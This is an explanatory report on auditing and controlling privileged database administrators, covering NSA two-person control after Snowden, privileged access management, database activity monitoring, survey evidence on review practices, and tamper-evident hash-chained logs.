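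|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Effective | The NSA had set up tiers of access based on assigned tasks |
| Count of system administrators | Effective | The NSA had identified them and removed privileged access from users who did not need it |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Server racks were unlocked at three of the four sites, and there was no guidance on managing keys |
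| Two-stage login for system administrators | Partial | The requirement did not extend to all high-risk users |
| Fewer privileged users | Ineffective | The number kept rising after a fresh enrolment |
| Fewer people authorised to move data on removable media | Ineffective | The number rose over the following year |
| Technology to oversee privileged users' activities | Ineffective | The NSA had not fully implemented it |

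The two-person initiative in the review covered server rooms, so it would not by itself have required a second person when an administrator typed commands at a desk elsewhere. Even inside the rooms, the auditors found too little oversight of people and equipment. Racks were unlocked at sites including the Utah Data Center, one of the NSA's main facilities. Requiring a second person at the door is of limited use if both people can then reach any machine without anyone keeping track.

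In its reply, the NSA called its progress "a good news story" and argued that no tactic could eliminate the threat. It said it had taken a "tactical and reactionary approach" because the danger was urgent. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that the situation had been urgent and that some risks had fallen. But the auditors found that the NSA had reported partly finished initiatives as complete and had written some of the supporting reports after declaring the work finished.

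The auditors chose initiatives that they thought carried higher risk, so the other 33 may have gone better. They also did not test whether two-person control stops a determined insider when an organisation applies it fully. Their findings do show that two-person control was hard to apply, even for an agency with a large security staff, a deadline and a recent disaster.

The difficulty arose partly because the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had cut the number of system administrators but could not document its total number of privileged users before and after the purge. Officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that they had kept the original list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. After the leak, the agency withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply with a justification.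 It treated the resulting number as a reduction, although it had no reliable earlier figure for comparison. The number then rose steadily. Time-limited credentials would at least have made some of that access expire without another purge.

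## What does privileged access management add?

After the Snowden leak, the NSA struggled to keep track of who held powerful accounts and whether they still needed them. Privileged access management (PAM) is meant to address this. A PAM system holds administrators' credentials, lends them for a limited time and records the sessions. It can connect the use of a powerful account to a named person and a stated reason, which a database log often can't do. But it has no record of sessions that bypass it, and it gives attackers another valuable target.

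### One managed session

Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*, built three PAM systems from commercial products in a NIST laboratory. NIST has since archived the draft guide without finishing it, so it is not an official standard, but it explains the mechanics well.

Suppose the payroll company had put its database behind a privileged access management system, and the DBA wanted to fix a slow report on Tuesday.

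1. The DBA logs in to the PAM system with a password and a one-time code from a phone, chooses the payroll database and enters a reason or a ticket number. This answers who wants access and why.
2. The system checks the request against its policy. For a sensitive database, the company can also require a colleague's approval, which shows who agreed to the access.
3. The vault, a protected store of passwords, releases the password for the database's administrator account. The password goes to the gateway, and the DBA never sees it.
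4. The gateway, a server that sits between the DBA and the database, logs in with that password and relays the session. Its log shows when the session began and which account the DBA used.
5. The gateway records the session, for example as a video of the screen. This partly answers what the DBA did. Recording is optional in the NIST design, so somebody has to turn it on.
6. The session ends when the DBA logs out or the time limit expires. The guide gives four hours as an example of a limit.
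7. The system changes the password. Anyone who had managed to copy the old one can no longer use it outside a recorded session.

The most distinctive part of this record is the reason for the access, which database logs rarely contain. NHI Management Group, an industry body, recommends tying each recording to a ticket or an approval. But the DBA supplies the reason, and it can be true but incomplete. If the DBA gave repairing the report as the reason and also changed a salary, somebody would have to compare the reason with the recording to discover the salary change.

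PAM also helps when several administrators share an account. Waltermire and colleagues describe an administrator who makes a mistake through a shared account. Without PAM, a manager has to search the logs and interview everyone who knew the password. With PAM, the session log shows who was using the account. The database's own log may still show only the shared account, so an investigator has to match the times in the two logs. An organisation can avoid this by setting up a separate account in the PAM system for each administrator, so that the database log distinguishes them too.

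In the laboratory tests, all three systems blocked access that the policy did not allow and could replay earlier sessions. The tests did not include attacks on the systems, so they show that the features work but not how well they would hold up against a skilled insider.

### Just-in-time access

Powerful accounts kept in a vault exist even when nobody is using them. With just-in-time access, the DBA has an ordinary account that gains extra rights only while a task lasts. In one of the NIST systems, the user logged in with a one-time code and the software checked that the policy allowed the request. The software then raised the rights of the user's own account on the target system and lowered them when the time ran out.

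Just-in-time access makes a stolen password much less useful. A DBA's account with permanent rights has them 168 hours a week. If the same DBA needs only two four-hour sessions, the account has those rights for 8 hours, or about 5% of the week. A thief could try to request another session but would also need the DBA's phone. Just-in-time access does less to restrain a dishonest DBA, who can wait for a legitimate task, although every session will at least require a request.

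In the NIST system, the user then connected directly to the target instead of through a gateway, so the record of the session depended on the target's own log and on monitoring software on the user's workstation. A DBA with temporarily raised rights may be able to change a database's audit settings during the session, so a company that uses just-in-time access should immediately copy the audit entries to another machine.

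### Break-glass access

If the PAM system fails, administrators still need a way to reach the servers. In the NIST design, a senior administrator can take credentials directly from the vault even when the directory that normally checks identities is down. Managers may also write emergency passwords on paper and lock them in a safe.

Emergency access routes tend to become routine because they are faster. An administrator has good reason to use one at three in the morning when payroll has stopped, but if nobody asks about it afterwards, they have little reason to wait for approval the next time. Temporary rights also tend to outlast the emergency, because people rarely complain about having too much access.

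Published counts of break-glass use are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns temporary access for projects in New South Wales, Australia, where the state's auditors examine its largest agencies every year. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Internal controls and governance 2024* (2024) rated one agency's failure to restrict privileged access during and after two system upgrades as high-risk. Another case from that audit appears in iTnews' *NSW agencies found wanting in privileged access review*. An agency created three privileged accounts during IT projects without documenting them, and disabled one of them only several months later. (Fujitsu's use of a powerful support role in the Post Office's Horizon system is a better-documented example.)

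An easy remedy is to have somebody outside the administrators' team review each use of break-glass access within a day or two, check it against the list of actual incidents and make sure that the emergency password has changed. The monthly total is also useful. If a company had one outage in a month and used break-glass access twelve times, its staff are probably using it for convenience, perhaps because normal approvals take too long.

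### What the gateway does not record

A PAM system records only the sessions that pass through it. Security analyst Adrian Lane pointed out in Dark Reading's *De-FUD-ing Privileged User Management* that anyone who intends to abuse a database will avoid the monitored route. He was criticising a product that monitored DBAs through a virtual desktop, but his objection applies to any gateway that people can avoid. If the payroll DBA still had a personal database login that worked from any desk, the PAM system would have no record of Tuesday's salary change.

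To close this gap, the company can set the network and the database to accept administrators' connections only from the gateway. It can also have the PAM system search for privileged accounts that the system doesn't yet manage. Waltermire and colleagues caution that this search will miss an account that exists only on one server unless somebody has included that server's local accounts in the scan.

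Lane also objected to relying on screen recordings. A DBA can run a stored procedure (a program kept inside the database) by entering its name. The recording will show the name and perhaps a completion message, but not which rows the procedure changed. An administration tool may make hundreds of changes after a single click, and a scheduled script can run overnight without any session to record. Database activity monitoring gives a much better account of such changes because it captures the commands that reach the database.

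Recordings are more useful for reads. If a DBA scrolls through a list of salaries, the video shows the list, whereas triggers and transaction logs record nothing. The recordings then contain confidential data, so the company has to restrict who can watch them.

Service accounts are harder to bring into a PAM system than people are. The payroll application logs in at all hours and can't enter a code from a phone. A vault can hold the application's password, but the application then has to fetch the new password whenever it changes. Older software may be unable to do this, so the password stays in a configuration file, and anyone who reads the file can use the password outside any managed session. Anyone who obtains an access key that nobody has registered with the vault can do the same.

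NHI Management Group reports that only 5.7% of organisations have full visibility of their service accounts. The group specialises in machine accounts and has an interest in drawing attention to them, so the figure is rough at best. But even if the true share were five times higher, most organisations would still have service accounts they couldn't fully trace.

### Comparing two records

Despite these gaps, there is a good case for PAM. It replaces shared passwords with named users and shortens the time a stolen credential is useful. Administrators never see the passwords, so they can't take them when they leave the company. Waltermire and colleagues accept that restricting privileged users does not prevent insider attacks, but argue that it can limit the damage.

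PAM also creates a second record of administrators' access, and comparing it with the database's log can reveal gaps in either one. For example, if the payroll company is supposed to log all DBA sessions in both places, a session that appears in only one suggests a gap in the other.

| Database log | PAM log | What the company should suspect |
|---|---|---|
| A DBA session on Tuesday at 14:05 | A matching session | Nothing yet, but a reviewer can compare the commands with the stated reason |
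| A DBA session on Tuesday at 14:05 | Nothing | The DBA, or someone with the DBA's password, went around the gateway |
| Nothing | An hour-long session | Database auditing was off or too narrow, or somebody removed entries |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, although a session could still have escaped both logs |

This comparison partly provides the second record that Zhao's proof requires, which must come from someone the audited party doesn't control, so the DBAs should not run the PAM system. The comparison must also be done regularly. A computer can do most of it, since matching names and times requires little judgment. But a person who understands databases has to decide whether an hour of commands was a reasonable way to fix a slow report, and in a small company that person may be the DBA.

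### New administrators and new targets

PAM systems have their own administrators, who decide which users can reach which servers and may be able to open the vault that holds everyone else's passwords. Waltermire and colleagues warn that an attacker who took over a PAM system's user interface could compromise any other part of the system. They recommend requiring two people to open the vault, preventing any administrator from changing the access policy alone, and limiting each component to one or two administrators.

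One suggestion is to use a second PAM system to control access to the first. This would help, but the second system would have administrators too, so the organisation eventually has to rely on two-person control or on trust. The logs also need protection. The NIST design encrypted log entries on their way to the monitoring system but stored them there as plain text, and an intruder on that system could have altered or deleted them.

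Attackers have already exploited a vendor's central position. BeyondTrust, which sells remote access and PAM software, detected unusual activity on 2 December 2024, according to the security company Wiz. By 5 December, BeyondTrust had found that someone had compromised a key to its remote support service, and it revoked the key. It told the US Treasury about the compromise on 8 December.

In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee, the Department of the Treasury (2024) said the attacker had used the stolen key to override the service's security and gain remote access to some employees' workstations and to unclassified documents on them. The Treasury attributed the attack to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability* links the breach to a previously unknown flaw in the product.

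The BeyondTrust service breached in the Treasury hack was a tool that technicians use to help staff with their computers, not a password vault, so the breach is weak evidence about vaults. The Treasury did not report that the attacker had reached any database, and BeyondTrust said the incident involved a limited number of customers (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Johns Creek company at center of U.S. Treasury hacking probe*). But the breach does show how much can depend on one credential held by a supplier. The Treasury also learned of the intrusion from the supplier, although it credited its own detailed logs with helping the response.

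Researchers have found serious flaws in vaults too. In 2025 Cyata, a start-up that sells identity security, announced 14 flaws in CyberArk and HashiCorp products that store passwords and keys, mainly for software. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaws included ways to bypass login checks, impersonate other users and steal the token that gives full control of a vault. SecurityWeek reported that nine were in HashiCorp Vault. CyberArk announced patches in July and said it knew of no attacks using the flaws in its products. Both companies issued fixes, so the flaws were real, although Cyata benefits from making vaults look risky. HashiCorp disclosed more vulnerabilities in August, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *HashiCorp security advisory (AV25-555)* (2025).

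In February 2026 attackers targeted another flaw in BeyondTrust's products, including Privileged Remote Access, which gives administrators and outside suppliers controlled access to servers. Someone without an account could use the flaw to run code on the system remotely (Qualys, *CISA Added BeyondTrust Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (CVE-2026-1731)*, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 13 February, according to Rapid7 (2026), and urged users to install the patch before 16 February. BeyondTrust said it was helping a limited number of customers who ran the software on their own servers to respond to attempted attacks.

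These cases mean that a company should patch its vault and gateway before almost anything else. Waltermire and colleagues also recommend putting PAM on a separate management network, so that an intruder on the office network has another boundary to cross. The cases don't show that companies would be safer without PAM, since administrators' passwords would then be in spreadsheets, scripts and people's memories.

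### How many organisations control privileged access?

Most figures on unmanaged privileged accounts come from companies that sell PAM products. The New South Wales audits are a better source, because the auditors have nothing to sell and return to many of the same agencies each year. However, the auditors mostly count agencies with weak controls, not unmanaged accounts.

The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Internal Controls and Governance 2017* covered 39 agencies and found that 68% did not manage privileged access adequately and 61% did not regularly monitor what privileged users did. Nearly a third did not restrict privileged access to appropriate staff, and only one in three of those agencies monitored it. About a fifth of all the agencies therefore neither restricted privileged access properly nor monitored its use.

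The auditors changed what they measured, so later results that look better are not directly comparable with earlier ones. *Internal Controls and Governance 2019* (2019) found that 35% of agencies did not review privileged users' activity. *Internal controls and governance 2021* (2021) gave a combined figure of 82% for problems with ordinary and privileged access. In 2024, nine of 26 agencies (35%) did not effectively restrict or monitor privileged accounts.

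The latest report, *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026), found weaknesses in how seven of 26 agencies managed user access, including too little monitoring of privileged users. This may be an undercount, because the year's tally excluded 138 older unresolved findings whose deadlines had not passed. The figures suggest that a substantial minority of large agencies still have such weaknesses despite annual audits, but they are not good evidence of a steady fall from 68% to 27%.

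Smaller organisations may do worse. iTnews' *Dozens of NSW councils still without basic cyber security controls, audit finds* reported that 68 NSW local councils did not monitor the activity logs of privileged accounts.

The audits don't show which agencies had bought PAM software, so they can't show how much it helps. The software probably wouldn't fix some of the failings. One agency in the 2017 audit had 37 privileged accounts, 33 of them dormant. An automated search could have listed them in minutes, but the agency had no formal process for deactivating privileged users, so somebody would still have had to take responsibility for closing them.

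## What can database activity monitoring see?

Database activity monitoring (DAM) tools capture the commands sent to a database and raise alerts about suspicious ones. They keep their records outside the database, where a DBA can't edit them, and they can cover sessions that never went through a PAM gateway. How much they capture depends on where they collect data, and every design has blind spots. A person also has to review the alerts, but surveys from 2010 to 2014 suggest most organisations audited their data security less than once a month.

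### Why companies bought these tools

In the 2000s, auditors wanted a record of DBAs' activity that the DBAs did not control. Native auditing could not provide one on its own, so the blog post *database activity monitoring tools* (2010) recommended DAM tools. In *Understanding and Selecting a Database Activity Monitoring Solution* (about 2008), Mogull ranked compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as the main reason for buying them, the payment card rules second, and companies' own security projects "a distant third". Five DAM vendors sponsored this buyer's guide, although Mogull says he developed the content independently.

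By Mogull's definition, a DAM product records every command, including administrators' reads, in real time or close to it. It stores the record securely outside the database and raises an alert when someone breaks a rule. For example, a company could set an alert for any DBA query that returns more than five results from a credit card column.

Some customers also wanted to avoid slowing down their databases. *Introduction to InfoSphere Guardium* (Lee, 2012), a set of IBM sales slides, describes a financial company that rejected native auditing because its database servers were already at 99% of capacity. Native auditing now slows databases less, so this reason is weaker, but the auditors' objection still applies.

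Guardium was one of the leading products. According to Globes' *IBM buying Guardium for $200m*, the company split off from another firm, Log-On, in 2002 and moved to Boston a year later. Security analyst Adrian Lane, who had spent four years competing against Guardium, recalled in *Guardium Acquired by IBM* (2009) that it had "a terrible product" in 2004 and that an audience of security professionals ridiculed its presenter. By 2006, he wrote, Guardium was consistently beating its rivals in direct comparisons.

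IBM bought Guardium on 30 November 2009. IBM's *Guardium Acquisition Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2009) reports that Guardium had about 400 clients, including banks, insurers and government organisations. Globes put the price at about $200 million. *IBM to buy Guardium for $225 m* (2009), a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald, repeated a higher figure from the newspaper TheMarker. Either price was roughly ten times the $21 million investors had put in.

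The market was still small. Lane estimated its 2009 revenue at about $85 million, so most organisations with sensitive databases were probably doing without a DAM product. Ogren Group's *Database activity monitoring lacks security lift* (2009) denied that the sale validated the market, and listed five vendors, including Symantec, that had already given up on it.

### Network, host and memory

DAM tools can collect commands in three places. A network collector receives a copy of the traffic to and from the database and picks out the commands. *Database Activity Monitoring (DAM)*, a paper on setting up one such product, calls this a common starting point. An agent is a program on the database's host that captures commands there and sends copies to a collector on another machine. A memory sensor also runs on the host, but reads the memory in which the database holds the commands it is processing.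 (Mogull treats it as a type of agent.)

| Design | What it captures | What it costs | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network capture | Commands that cross the monitored network, usually with their results | Extra hardware, but no load on the database server | Network administrators and whoever runs the collector |
| Agent on the host | Commands from the network and from the host itself, often including those inside stored procedures | Up to 3–5% of performance for leading products, and software on every server | The host's system administrators, and whoever runs the collector |
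| Memory sensor | Commands still in memory, wherever they came from | Processor time, and software that understands each database's memory | The host's system administrators, and whoever runs the collector |

The main advantage of network capture is its independence from the DBA, who normally has no access to the collector. Its main weakness is that it misses local activity. The collector can record the command if the payroll DBA changes the salary from a desk across the office, but not if the DBA is logged in on the database server itself, because the command then never crosses the network. It also misses commands entered through a remote console session, since the network then carries keystrokes and screen contents instead of database commands. Wheatman gave a similar warning about administrators who walk into the data centre and use the machine directly. Mogull recommended network capture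 only in combination with a method that covers local activity.

Encryption also limits network capture. A collector can detect that two machines are exchanging encrypted traffic but can't read the commands. Mogull's solution was to decrypt the traffic at a device in front of the database and put the collector between that device and the database, which leaves the last stretch of the network unencrypted. The collector could instead hold the decryption keys, but Nissan notes that decrypting large volumes of traffic takes a lot of time and computing power. An agent can avoid the problem if it captures commands after the host has decrypted them.

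Stored procedures are hard to monitor for a different reason. Suppose the payroll DBA runs a procedure that changes 400 salaries. The network carries only a short request to run it, and the changes happen inside the database engine, so a network collector records little more than the screen recording in a PAM system would. *Using IBM InfoSphere Guardium for monitoring and auditing IBM DB2 for i* (Zeidenstein and Anderson, 2012) confirms that Guardium's older network method could not monitor commands that ran inside programs and procedures on the DB2 for i server, although its newer agent could.

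Agents have fewer blind spots, but they run on the database server, within easier reach of the people they monitor. In the system that Zeidenstein and Anderson describe, the agent sends its data straight to the collector and never writes it to the server's disk, so administrators have no local copy to edit. But the settings that decide what it sends are on that server, and a user with a particular authority on the server can start or stop the agent from Guardium's console, which also shows whether it is running. A company should therefore give control of the agent to someone other than the DBAs, record every change to its settings and have the security team investigate whenever it stops.

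An agent may also depend on the database software more than its marketing suggests. For DB2 for i, Guardium's agent collects commands from the database's own performance monitor and other events from the operating system's audit journal. Some DAM tools simply collect native audit entries remotely. Mogull notes that this can also cover local activity, but it requires an administrative account on the database and slows the database as much as native auditing does. It also has the same gaps as native auditing.

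The main difficulty for a memory sensor is timing. A database reuses its memory, so the sensor has to read each command before a newer one replaces it. Nissan found that one area of MySQL's memory could hold about 10,000 queries. On a database that ran 2,000 queries a second, a sensor relying on that area would have about five seconds to read each query before it was overwritten.

For a company worried about its own DBAs, an agent is usually the best single choice, and adding network capture is worthwhile for the most sensitive databases. If the network collector records a command that the agent missed, the security team has a good reason to check the agent. Neither method helps with a backup restored on another machine or a database that nobody has thought to monitor. In Database Trends and Applications' *DBA—Security Superhero* (2014), two-fifths of the data managers surveyed admitted that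 they didn't know where all their organisation's sensitive data was.

### Tracing a service account to a person

Even an agent that captures every command may record only the service account's name. DAM tools use two main methods to recover the clerk's name.

In the simpler method, the application passes the name along, as with Oracle's client identifiers. Guardium's agent for DB2 for i can record several fields that the application may fill in, including a user ID and a workstation name.

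The other method is to monitor both the application and the database, then match requests in one to changes in the other. Suppose the payroll application receives a request from a clerk at 10:02:15 and the service account updates a salary a fraction of a second later. A tool designed around how the application handles requests can connect the update to the clerk. Lee lists built-in support for large business suites, including PeopleSoft and SAP. A company that wrote its own payroll software would probably have to do more of the work itself. Matching by time alone becomes unreliable when many clerks are active at once.

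Neither method will identify a DBA who logs in directly with the service account's password, but the tool may still flag the session. Mogull suggests checking where the service account connects from and also alerting whenever it runs a command outside its usual narrow set. Lee says the financial company with overloaded servers caught DBAs using Excel and shared credentials to access databases. He doesn't say whether they did any harm, and the case comes from sales material, but it is a plausible example of what direct monitoring can find.

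Like PAM systems, some DAM products prompt the DBA for the number of an approved change request. The tool attaches that number to every change that follows, so a reviewer can compare the request with the commands the DBA ran instead of watching a recording.

### How much of it does anyone notice?

A tool can capture a harmful command without anyone noticing. The tool also has to flag the command, and a person has to examine the flag. A rough estimate of the chance of detection is therefore:

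share detected = share captured × share of those flagged × share of flags examined

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The payroll company's tool captures 90% of harmful acts by DBAs, and its rules flag half of those. The tool raises 200 flags a day, nearly all for harmless activity, and each takes ten minutes to examine. One analyst with 400 minutes a day can examine 40 of them, or 20%. The company therefore detects 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9% of the harmful acts.

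| Change | Captured | Flagged | Examined | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 20% | 9% |
| A tool that captures everything | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| A second analyst | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| Narrower rules that raise only 50 flags a day | 90% | 30% | 80% | About 22% |

In this example, a perfect collector barely raises the detection rate, while a second analyst doubles it. Narrower rules raise it slightly more than a second analyst does, even though they flag fewer of the harmful acts, because the analyst can examine most of the remaining flags. Real numbers could change this ranking, but a company that examines few of its flags will gain little from capturing more activity.

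The calculation assumes that the analyst picks flags at random and recognises misuse when they see it. An analyst who starts with the most serious flags would do better, but one who doesn't understand databases might do worse, because a dishonest change can look like routine maintenance.

Repeated misuse is easier to detect, but only if the gaps in monitoring are random. With a 9% chance of catching each act, the company would have about a 61% chance of catching at least one of ten separate acts. If the DBA always works on the server itself and the company has only network capture, the chance is zero however many times the DBA does it. An average capture rate can therefore be misleading, because a dishonest DBA, unlike an ordinary one, may choose a route that avoids monitoring.

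Detection also depends on the choice of rules. Mogull distinguishes fixed rules from profiles, in which the tool learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Profiles suit applications, whose behaviour is fairly regular, but a DBA's work is varied enough to cause many false alarms. Profiles also fail if the tool has learned to treat misuse as normal. A volume limit would catch Wheatman's example of a call centre employee who normally opens about 50 customers' records a day and suddenly opens thousands, but it would miss a DBA who changes one salary.

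For DBAs, a simple rule that flags any direct access to the salary table may work better. Wheatman argues that privileged users almost never need to access the contents of the tables they manage. If that is true at the payroll company, the rule should produce few false alarms, and the analyst could examine every alert.

### What the Oracle user group surveys found

Between 2008 and 2014, the Independent Oracle Users Group repeatedly surveyed its members about data security. The surveys give some idea of how many organisations monitored their databases and how often they checked the results. The evidence is rough because Oracle, which sold security products, sponsored the research, and the members who replied may not have been typical. In 2008, 57% of the respondents were DBAs themselves.

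McKendrick (2008), in *Informe sobre la seguridad de los datos de IOUG 2008*, reported on 316 responses. Seven in ten respondents used native auditing to monitor database activity. But only 47% regularly checked their production databases for security problems or configuration changes. That figure includes manual checks, so the share using automated tools was presumably lower. Among those who monitored their production databases, 68% watched what privileged users did. Nearly a third of all respondents said users could bypass applications and reach the data directly.

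In the same survey, 9% of respondents said privileged users had misused their access to sensitive data, and 44% didn't know whether this had ever happened. The second figure is more worrying because it means the 9% could be far too low.

Later surveys showed little improvement in how often organisations reviewed their data security. In 2010, 15% audited it at least once a month, and 23% did in about 2013, according to Dark Reading's *7 Habits Of Highly Secure Database Administrators*. In 2014 the figure was about 17%. The drop after 2013 may not be real, because the questions may have differed from year to year. In each survey, though, more than three-quarters of organisations audited less than once a month. Some audits also lacked detail. One respondent quoted by Dark Reading could tell who had accessed a database and when, but usually not which data.

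Database Trends and Applications' *WANTED*, which covers the 2014 survey of 353 members, found relatively little progress towards good practice since 2008. Oracle's *DBA* (2014) reports that 65% of respondents could not determine whether privileged users were abusing their access. Auditors had been asking this question, and native auditing had been common for years, but having logs evidently did not enable most of these organisations to answer it.

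These surveys are more than a decade old, and both the tools and the analysis of alerts have changed a lot since. However, the New South Wales audit of 2026 still found too little monitoring of privileged users at some large agencies.

### Blocking administrators

If few people review alerts, a company might prefer the tool to stop a harmful command before it runs, as Database Vault does. Many DAM products could already block commands when Mogull wrote his guide, but most customers used them only to record activity and raise alerts.

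Guardium introduced a feature called S-GATE that blocks only privileged users. Lee's slides show how it works:

1. A DBA sends a command to the database.
2. The software on the database server holds the command and asks the Guardium collector to check it against the company's policy.
3. If the policy allows the command, the software releases it to the database.
4. If not, the software ends the session, and the company can also lock the DBA out until a chosen date.

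Commands from the application servers go through without waiting. Help Net Security's *Block privileged users from accessing sensitive data* repeats Guardium's promise that customers could use the feature "without the risk of blocking legitimate access" and that DBAs could still do backups, patching and tuning. The promise suggests that customers were afraid of blocking legitimate work. A mistaken block on the payroll application could stop everyone from being paid, whereas a mistaken alert wastes ten minutes of an analyst's time.

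Limiting the blocks to administrators reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. A DBA repairing a damaged salary table may have to read and change the data in it, and the policy can't easily distinguish this from misuse. Such repairs are most likely to be needed in an emergency, when a delay does the most harm. The company also has to decide whether to hold or allow all administrators' commands if the collector stops responding. Holding them could prolong an outage, but allowing them would remove the protection.

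For emergencies, Guardium offers a form of break-glass access, in which the company lets a named user reach a particular server until a set date and records everything that user does.

As with native auditing, exempting the service account by name also exempts anyone who has its password. Lee suggests blocking anyone who tries to reach sensitive tables from outside the financial application, which is a better test. But the tool can block only the commands it captures, so blocking misses the same commands that alerts do.

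A sensible compromise is to block the few actions that DBAs should almost never take, such as reading the salary table or creating new accounts, and alert on everything else. The company could first test the rules without enforcing them, as in Database Vault's simulation mode.

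## Can a log be made tamper-evident, and would that make it complete?

Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident if someone outside the administrators' control keeps a short summary of the log and regularly checks the log against it. Cryptography can't make the log complete, because it protects an entry only after a system has written it. Organisations can find some missing entries by numbering events where they occur or by comparing two independent records. Investigators can also compare the log with traces the database leaves on disk and in memory, although many of those traces soon disappear.

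### A chain of five entries

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing the data even slightly gives a different hash, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same one. A hash chain uses this to link the entries in a log:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Each hash depends on its own entry and, through the previous hash, on every earlier entry.

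Suppose the payroll application logs five salary changes in a week, to 41, 36, 58, 47 and 55 thousand. Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy function: multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new salary, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from 0. (The toy function would be useless in practice, because anyone could work out another entry with the same hash.)

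| Position | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after someone deletes the third | Rebuilt hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 36 | 310 | 36 | 310 |
| 3 | 58 | 695 | 47 | 684 |
| 4 | 47 | 655 | 55 | 322 |
| 5 | 55 | 420 | None | None |

If an administrator deletes the third entry and does nothing else, the chain has a broken link. The entry for 47 still has its old hash of 655, but recalculating that hash from the one that now precedes it gives 684. If the administrator can also replace the later hashes, the shorter chain is consistent and contains no evidence of the deletion.

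Suppose the application had already sent the third hash, 695, to an outside party. The rebuilt chain has 684 in that position, so comparing the two exposes the deletion. The outside party needs to keep only the hash, not the log. It could instead keep the latest hash, 420, which depends on all five entries. That would also reveal entries missing from the end of the chain, like those in Shaw's crash experiment, if a hash covering them had been sent off the machine before the crash.

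However, the application never logs the DBA's direct change of a salary from 58,000 to 64,000, so the chain has the same five entries and hashes as before. It still verifies, and its last hash matches the outside copy. A stronger hash function or more outside copies wouldn't reveal the change, because nobody has altered the log.

### Keeping the digest out of reach

The latest hash, which summarises the whole log, is often called a digest. Anyone who can rewrite both the log and the stored digest can make the two agree, so the digest must be kept where the log's administrators can't edit it, such as in another company's service or in storage that doesn't allow overwriting. As with remote copies of audit entries, the DBA must have no rights over that service or storage.

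A digest protects only the entries that existed when the system sent it. If the payroll company sends one every midnight, someone who takes control of the log at 3 p.m. could rewrite the previous 15 hours of entries without contradicting any digest. Sending one every minute would reduce this to at most one minute of entries and require 1,440 very short messages a day.

### What the main designs assume

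The best-known designs differ mainly in who must be trusted and for how long. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), considered a machine that works properly until an attacker takes it over. The machine starts with a secret key shared with a trusted computer elsewhere. Each log entry includes a code that only a holder of the current key could have produced. After each entry, the machine puts the key through a one-way function, keeps the result as the next key and destroys the old one.

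An attacker who takes over after entry 1,000 finds the key for entry 1,001 but can't use it to compute the earlier keys. The attacker can delete old entries but can't forge replacements, and the trusted computer will detect the deletion the next time the two machines communicate. The old entries are also encrypted, so the attacker can't check whether they contain evidence of the break-in.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that after the takeover, the machine will log "whatever the attacker wants it to write." Cryptography also can't prevent deletion, so preventing it requires write-once hardware such as a printer. They thought their method was worthwhile only if the machine lacked a fast, reliable connection to the trusted computer, because otherwise it could send each entry there immediately. The 1999 journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, likewise covers only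 entries made before the takeover.

This works better against an outside intruder than against a DBA, who may have had full rights since the database was installed. Kelsey later wrote that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", in a message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), a post to a cryptography mailing list.

Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg (2004), in *Tamper Detection in Audit Logs*, put the chain inside the database engine. Their modified MySQL keeps every old version of each row in an audited table, with the times when it applied. The engine hashes the rows that each transaction changes and links the hashes. Once a day, it sends the latest hash to an outside notary service, which returns a dated receipt. An independent validator can later rescan the table, recalculate the chain and ask the notary whether the results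 match.

Snodgrass and colleagues assumed that the intruder, possibly an employee or even an auditor, eventually controls the database software, the operating system and the hardware. Only the notary and the validator have to remain trustworthy. In tests with simulated bank accounts, auditing added 9% to 16% to the running time in most cases, even though the system contacted the notary every five seconds instead of once a day.

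The original scheme reveals only whether somebody has tampered with the log. Pavlou and Snodgrass (2008), in *Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering*, added checks that narrow down when and where the tampering happened, but they did not try to identify the intruder.

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), trusted the logging system least, assuming that whoever runs it may be dishonest from the start. The programs that submit events need to behave correctly only while submitting them, and at least one auditor must be honest. The logger returns a signed digest for each new event, and the program passes it to the auditors, who can then demand proof that a particular event is still in the log or that a new digest covers the same history as an old one.

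With a simple chain, such proofs would be very large, so Crosby and Wallach used a Merkle tree. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the system hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains. In a log of four entries, proving that the third is present takes only two other hashes, the fourth entry's and the combined hash of the first two. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. To prove that one event was present in a log of 80 million, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core.

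Small proofs make frequent checks practical, but somebody still has to request the proofs. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log isn't tamper-evident if nobody audits it. They also recognise that insiders might want to act without logging what they do, and the proofs cover an event only after a program has submitted it to the log.

### Microsoft's SQL Ledger

Microsoft brought these ideas to a mainstream database with the feature described in *SQL Ledger* (Antonopoulos, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021). Microsoft says it helps protect data from highly privileged users, including DBAs and system administrators. The feature builds a Merkle tree over the rows each transaction changes and another over the transactions in a block, then links the blocks in a hash chain. Customers can keep the newest block's hash, called the digest, in storage that doesn't allow changes or in a separate Microsoft ledger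 service.

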